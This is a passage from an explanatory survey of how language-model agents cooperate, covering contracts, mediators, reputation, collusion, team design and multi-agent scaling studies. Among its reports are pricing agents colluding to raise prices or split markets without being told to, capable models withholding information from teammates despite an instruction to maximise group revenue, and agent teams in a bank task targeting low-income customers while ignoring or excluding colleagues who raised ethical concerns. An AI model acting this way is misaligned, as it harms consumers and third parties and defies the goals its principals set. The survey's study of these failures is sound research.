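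Agents can sign contracts that make payments depend on what they do. For example, a contract might require a lone defector to pay the other agent 2. The defector then gets 1 instead of 3, and its victim gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other agent does. If both cooperate, no money changes hands. As with the fine in the first section, this works only if both agents accept the contract first.

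Language-model agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the winning proposal went into the game. Each agent then decided whether to use it, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Take any Nash equilibrium of the original game and any combination of actions that gives every agent more. Mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium with those higher payoffs, as do repetition and the fuller form of reputation if another round is likely enough. None of these equilibria relies on a threat that an agent wouldn't want to carry out. (For the simpler form of reputation, the proof does allow such threats.)

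The proof uses the same idea in each case. Agents follow a plan to cooperate and return to the bad equilibrium if anyone deviates. With a mediator, for instance, they delegate only if the right proposal wins the vote, and defect otherwise.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Under all four mechanisms, everyone defecting (and rejecting any contract) is still an equilibrium. In these dilemmas, the mechanisms therefore lower the price of stability to 1 but don't change the price of anarchy. Experiments are needed to test whether language-model agents reach the good equilibrium.

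### What the agents did

The table puts welfare on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
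| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Delegated mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, the only one with three players. One refusal stops a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". The contracts agents proposed for the public goods game were more robust, because 94 per cent made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did.

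Contracts also moved payoffs between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it could get from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available.

Reputation did badly partly because agents seldom started cooperating. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time. Agents then defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet.

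Showing the fuller record lowered the score further, but this may not hold generally. Tewolde and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of memory length and chance of another round, and scores were higher with the fuller record in two of them.

The mechanisms rank in nearly the reverse order when the problem is coordination. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which the best equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 5. Agents averaged 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from contracts, perhaps because the contracts made a simple game harder to follow. Agents in a stag hunt already have an incentive to cooperate if they expect others to, and a contract is a complicated way to create that expectation.

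### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The six models start with equal shares of a population. In each of 1,000 steps, the share of a model grows or shrinks according to how much it earns against the current mix. This lifted the score to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, the same process lowered it from 0.07 to 0.02. (They didn't run it for reputation, because its results depend on the whole group of partners and not on separate match-ups.)

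GPT-4o did badly under selection both with and without the mechanisms. It lost ground without them because it cooperated while others took advantage, and with a mediator because it often failed to delegate, so a mechanism can reverse which habits succeed.

The near-perfect scores mean that the highest earners among these six models cooperate with one another under the mechanisms, not that agents learn to cooperate. No model changes its behaviour during the 1,000 steps, and the simulation uses the payoffs from the original match-ups throughout. It doesn't test a new model trained to exploit a mediator's plan or a badly worded contract. The starting mix also matters, because a newcomer would have nobody to cooperate with in a population made up almost entirely of agents that defect and reject every contract.

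### Writing and enforcing a contract

CoopEval's program carries out every contract exactly. Wyse and colleagues varied the form of the contract. Before crossing the board, players could negotiate over which squares each would pay for. In one version, a model turned the agreement into a short table, both players confirmed it, and the program then made the payments. Agents reached 89 per cent of the highest possible joint score under these contracts, compared with 77 per cent without contracts. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a model read the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next move.

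Contracts in ordinary language could be worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with the program's contracts and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game, so the players still had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 of these deals per game under the program's contracts but only 1.4 under contracts in ordinary language. When they turned down a deal, they usually argued that the contract made it unnecessary. The main problem seems to have been that players overestimated what they had agreed.

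A contract may also help only one side. On boards where only one player needed help to finish, the program's contracts raised that player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the other player's. The theorem in *CoopEval* assumes an outcome that every agent prefers, and these players often failed to find one.

Enforcement can have its own costs, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms largely ignore them. In its simulated financial system, compensation payments use up the payer's resources, and commitments change what the payer still has at risk.

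### When cooperation harms someone else

The analysis above counts only the players' welfare. Suppose two sellers can each charge 2 or 4 for a product that costs nothing to make. Two buyers would pay up to 6 and a third up to 3. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge 4, the third buyer drops out and each seller earns 4. A seller that undercuts the other serves all three buyers and earns 6, and if both charge 2, each earns 3 on average. Charging 2 is therefore the dominant strategy.

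For the sellers, this is a social dilemma with a price of anarchy of 8/6, or about 1.33. When both charge 2, the buyers gain 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and total welfare is 15, the highest possible. If the sellers cooperate and both charge 4, they gain 2 between them and the buyers lose 5. With the buyers included, the price of anarchy is 1, so a mechanism that helps the sellers cooperate can only lower total welfare. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

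Messages can help sellers collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language-model sellers that could message one another consistently asked for more than the competitive price, and their asking prices converged over 30 rounds. Sellers without messages did so only in the first ten rounds. However, the sellers with messages made less total profit than those without, evidently because they had trouble getting buyers to pay the higher prices. They profited more from their high asking prices near the end.

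Other experiments find high prices without any messages. In one that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises, pricing agents quickly exceeded the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude or avoid competing. A prompt that emphasised long-run profit sometimes pushed prices above what a monopolist would charge, which reduces the sellers' own profits. When the prompt instead pointed out that lower prices can increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents given the first prompt already understood this effect, so the prompts seem to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

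Repeated pricing can support collusion for the same reason that repetition supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If sellers can tell when a rival has cut its price, the threat of a price war can deter them from undercutting. The threat works only on sellers that care enough about future profits. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents raised prices by 22 per cent when running on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 per cent on GPT-5-mini, while short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents lowered them by 29 per cent.

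Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't prevent collusion in that study, because the larger one tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion. It also describes an earlier experiment in which two GPT agents sold the same two products and divided the market without exchanging a message. Each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Dividing a market this way can lower production costs, but it leaves each product with a single seller.

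## Why do agents with a shared goal still lose efficiency?

When every agent's payoff is the team's result, any switch that helps one agent helps them all. The team's best plan is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 and contracts and delegated mediators are unnecessary. Teams can still lose efficiency because each member knows only part of the situation, because they have settled into a poor way of working together, or because messages take time and money.

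### A firm with two sales agents

Team theory is the study of how people who share a goal but know different things should act, and what they should tell one another. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set it out in a 1972 book. A small example of such a team shows all three losses. Two sales agents work for the same firm. Each receives one offer, worth 20 or 8 with equal probability, and accepts or rejects it. The first job the firm takes on costs it 4, but a second costs 24 because staff have to work overtime.

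| Plan | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 tells agent 2 its offer, and the firm takes only the better job | 13 |
| No messages; each agent accepts only an offer of 20 | 11 |
| No messages; agent 1 accepts every offer and agent 2 accepts none | 10 |

Without messages, the best plan is to accept only high offers. The firm then earns 12 when both offers are high, 16 when one is, and nothing when neither is. One message raises average earnings by 2, so it is worth sending only if it costs less than 2. The last plan in the table is inefficient, but neither agent can improve it alone. Agent 2 would lose the firm 4 by accepting an offer of 20, and agent 1 would turn away profitable work by rejecting any offer.

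Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes research at Emory and Stanford in which language-model teams did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew who the expert was. They tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and the problem grew with team size. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

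Team theory assumes that every member pursues the common goal, but telling language models to do so doesn't guarantee it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models still withheld information. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while less competent ones needed explicit protocols, which roughly doubled their performance.

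Dividing work can also make a team neglect part of its goal. Infobae reports on a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme in which teams beat single agents on the business objective in all 12 simulated tasks but did worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team targeted people in low-income areas, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Agents with narrow jobs had ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models.

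### One agent or a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their outputs are joined. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

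*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The 2026 revision of the preprint gives results by task. The changes in the table are relative, so the 80.8 per cent gain on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

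| Benchmark and task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information online | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
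| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft: making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average. Records of individual runs help explain the best and worst results. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed operations. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

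The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A statistical model that also used features of the task and the team's communication correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing.

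Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and the table supports their caution. Single agents do about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but centralised teams do far better on one and clearly worse on the other. A low success rate leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the work divides well. Runs averaged just 4,800 reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the threshold may not apply to projects that take an agent hours or days.

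The study measures error amplification in two ways. The first divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, which gives only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for example, failed 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent for one agent. The researchers estimated the second measure from records of the agents' work. With a single agent set at 1, it is 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. The last figure does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent.

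The preprint describes the larger figures as extra work caused by coordination failures, which is odd because independent agents don't coordinate at all. Their figure of 17.2 more plausibly reflects unchecked mistakes, since no one compares their outputs before joining them. A majority vote might have caught some errors. In the statistical analysis, error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself, but it did more harm on tasks where a single agent already did well.

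Communication also used up the budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, decentralised and centralised teams took 26 and 28, and hybrid teams took 44. The total budget was fixed, so more turns left less of it for reasoning in each turn.

### Waiting, overwriting and repeating

Computer scientists have long faced similar problems when they spread a job over many machines. Amdahl's law gives the most that a team of *s* workers can speed up a job if a share *p* of it can be done in parallel:

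speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Five workers can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 per cent of it can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20 per cent can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, some of which depended on others. The researchers either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents choose their own.

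| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Jobs with more parallel work gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, but most teams fell short of the limit. Teams that chose their own subtasks were typically slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work, or replaced files that other agents had already finished. They also started subtasks that depended on code not yet written. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

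The number of possible conversations grows quickly with team size. Five agents who can all message one another form 10 pairs, and ten agents form 45, whereas a coordinator needs only one link to each worker. In the experiment, message counts rose with team size. Teams that chose their own work sent far more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but completed nothing, but they waited less for slow members because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work.

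This comparison probably makes central control look better than it is, because the researchers who assigned the subtasks already knew how they depended on one another. A coordinating agent would have to work out those dependencies and could get them wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, where a model did the coordinating, centralised teams succeeded slightly less often on average than decentralised ones (46.3 per cent compared with 47.7 per cent).

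On the least parallel jobs, even teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

A method called LATTE is meant as a compromise between fixed assignments and free choice. The agents build and update a shared graph that records which subtasks depend on which, who is doing each one and how far along it is. Agents can use the graph to find work that is ready, and can add tasks they discover. The graph saves them some negotiation, as the written rule that prevented deadlock in DPBench did. In its developers' tests, LATTE used less time, fewer tokens and fewer messages than standard designs. It also reduced file conflicts and duplicated work, and was at least as accurate.

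A team's success rate can hide this kind of waste. *Beyond Task Success* examined teams in Collab-Overcooked, a cooking game where agents with different roles coordinate in ordinary language. Teams that completed their tasks often repeated actions, responded late to requests or never fulfilled them, and needed a checking program to correct their moves. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. The researchers added kitchens where either agent could finish the dish alone, so working together was useful only if it saved effort. Prompting agents to think about what their partner knew or wanted improved some measures but didn't reliably remove the waste.

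### What extra agents can't add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a team of agents can do no better on average than a single ideal decision-maker with all the same evidence. They model the team as a network in which agents receive evidence, pass messages forward and finally choose an action. The team's action can depend on the right answer only through that evidence, and the ideal decision-maker already makes the best use of it. In the sales example, someone who saw both offers could earn an average of 13, and no arrangement of agents could earn more.

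When all the agents start from the same evidence, designing a team with limited communication amounts to choosing how to summarise that evidence for whoever acts last. Ao and colleagues also calculate what the summary costs. Let *Y* be the right answer, *B* the shared evidence and *M* the final message. If the team reports probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, relying on *M* instead of *B* raises the expected penalty by

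*I*(*Y*; *B* | *M*),

which is the information about *Y* that *B* contains and *M* leaves out. In a chain of agents, the losses at each step add up. An agent that only rereads the message can't recover what is missing, but a database search or a test that runs the team's code can bring in something new.

In an experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent alone to 41.2 per cent in a relay of two agents and 22.5 per cent in a relay of five, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A last agent that could read the question itself would be unlikely to do so badly, so the experiment seems to measure the loss from relaying information rather than from teamwork in general. Accuracy also depended on the form of the messages, with a three-agent relay scoring 43.5 per cent in its ordinary version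 and 75.2 per cent in one built around probabilities. On made-up facts that the model couldn't have known, access to a tool raised accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent.

The theorem compares teams with an ideal decision-maker, and a real model can fall well short of that. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two sets of reasoning problems. With equal computing budgets, one agent nearly always matched or beat five kinds of team. But teams did better when the researchers heavily corrupted the text, apparently because splitting up the work helped separate relevant information from noise. Teams also helped weaker models more, though an ideal decision-maker wouldn't have needed the help in either case.

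Ao and colleagues warn that many gains attributed to teamwork may come from seeing more evidence. This may apply to the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study, where team members searched different sources in parallel. The team may have found more evidence than a single agent did, even though the total budget was the same.

Large teams can be very productive when they have a reliable way to check their work. РБК-Украина's *Google собрала ИИ-агентов в команды* describes Teamwork, a Google tool that gives each agent only the files it needs for a narrow job and has other agents check the results from scratch. Over 28,800 runs, one version wrote about 1.8 million lines for the proof checker Lean to formalise the Weil conjectures, which mathematicians had proved by 1974. Ao and colleagues count an executable check like this as new information, unlike another agent's opinion of the same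 text.

### Designing teams around an equilibrium

Some researchers use equilibrium ideas to design teams that communicate less or coordinate more reliably. In ECON, a method from *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), each agent estimates how the others are likely to answer, without reading what they wrote, and chooses the response with the highest expected reward given that estimate. The system then combines the responses centrally. Training aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response given its beliefs about the others.

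The paper proves a tighter regret bound for ECON than for methods that don't aim for an equilibrium. Across six benchmarks, ECON did 11.2 per cent better on average than other multi-agent methods and used 21.4 per cent less computation. Such a bound is useful only if the agents get close to equilibrium during training. Untrained models can't be relied on to do so, since several in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment took little account of the other player's preferences.

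In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem with ECON, which they developed earlier. Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't determine which one the agents will follow. One agent may divide up a problem while another prepares to debate it, and the team then fails even though either approach would have worked if both had used it. If agents keep switching between such conventions, their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

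DICE removes the ambiguity by rewarding each agent for randomising, measured by the entropy of its choices. The weight on this reward, called the temperature, can differ between agents and situations. To see how it works, suppose two agents each choose A or B and get 1 if they match. Without the extra reward, they can always choose A, always choose B, or both toss coins. With a temperature of *τ*, an agent that expects its partner to choose A with probability *q* chooses A with probability

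1 / (1 + *e*^(−(2*q* − 1)/*τ*)).

If *τ* is at least 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose by coin toss, so they match half the time. If *τ* is 1/4, they can match about 96 per cent of the time, but there are several equilibria. A unique equilibrium is therefore efficient only if something else, such as a strong built-in preference for A, leads both agents toward the same choice.

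The general guarantee requires the reward for randomising to outweigh agents' influence on one another's best choices. When this holds, the equilibrium is unique, training approaches it at a steady rate, and total regret stays bounded however long the agents play. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can be too strict at the scale of language models, so they use it mainly to guide the design and to derive measures of stability. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, a version of DICE that only adjusts the models' prompts gained 4.3 percentage points on average over comparable methods, and a version that retrains the models gained 8.5. These gains are evidence that DICE works in practice, but they don't show that the models meet the condition.

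MAC-SPGG, which Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, introduced, treats teamwork as a public goods game in which *n* agents take turns. Each agent reads either the previous agent's answer or all earlier ones, then writes its own. The last answer is the team's. If *c*ᵢ is the quality of agent *i*'s answer, *ℓ*ᵢ its cost, *C* the quality of the last answer and *B* the standard for success, the agent's reward is

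−*ℓ*ᵢ + *ρC*/*n* − *P* × [1 if *C* < *B*, otherwise 0] + *γc*ᵢ*C*/*B*.

Each agent's payoff is its share of the team's result, minus the effort it spends and, if the team fails, a penalty *P*. The agent also gets a bonus for good work when the team does well. Liang and colleagues prove that if *ρ*, *γ* and *P* are large enough, there is only one equilibrium without empty threats, and in it every agent contributes and the team succeeds.

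Part of this result follows from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that every answer's quality is above some positive minimum, so every agent contributes something whatever it does. It also assumes that each agent's share of an extra point of *C* is worth more than what the agent gives up to produce that point. The last agent, whose answer determines *C*, would therefore have no reason to free-ride even without the bonus.

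Liang and colleagues also assume that cost rises ever faster with quality. They justify this by noting that computation grows with the square of a text's length, but a longer answer isn't necessarily better. They acknowledge that language models aren't perfectly rational and rely on prompts and reinforcement learning to make agents respond to the reward, but the proof applies to agents that maximise it exactly.

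The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each team has three copies of the model, and each copy reads only the answer before its own.

| Set-up | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, shown worked examples | 92% | 67% |
| Team without MAC-SPGG | 77% | 71% |
| Team with MAC-SPGG | 94% | 78% |

On the maths problems, most of the improvement only recovered accuracy that the agents had lost by working in sequence. Accuracy also depended on which agent answered last. In mixed teams of three models, it was 90 to 96 per cent on GSM8K when a larger model did so and 61 to 72 per cent when the smallest did. Liang and colleagues also tested ECON, which scored 89 and 64 per cent on the two benchmarks, slightly below the single Qwen agent, although they were testing a rival to their own method.

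Free-riding arises in MAC-SPGG because each agent's reward includes a penalty for its own work. A designer could avoid this by giving every agent the same reward, the quality of the final answer minus the penalties for all agents' work. The table compares results with and without the whole mechanism, so it doesn't show whether training on this shared reward would have worked as well.
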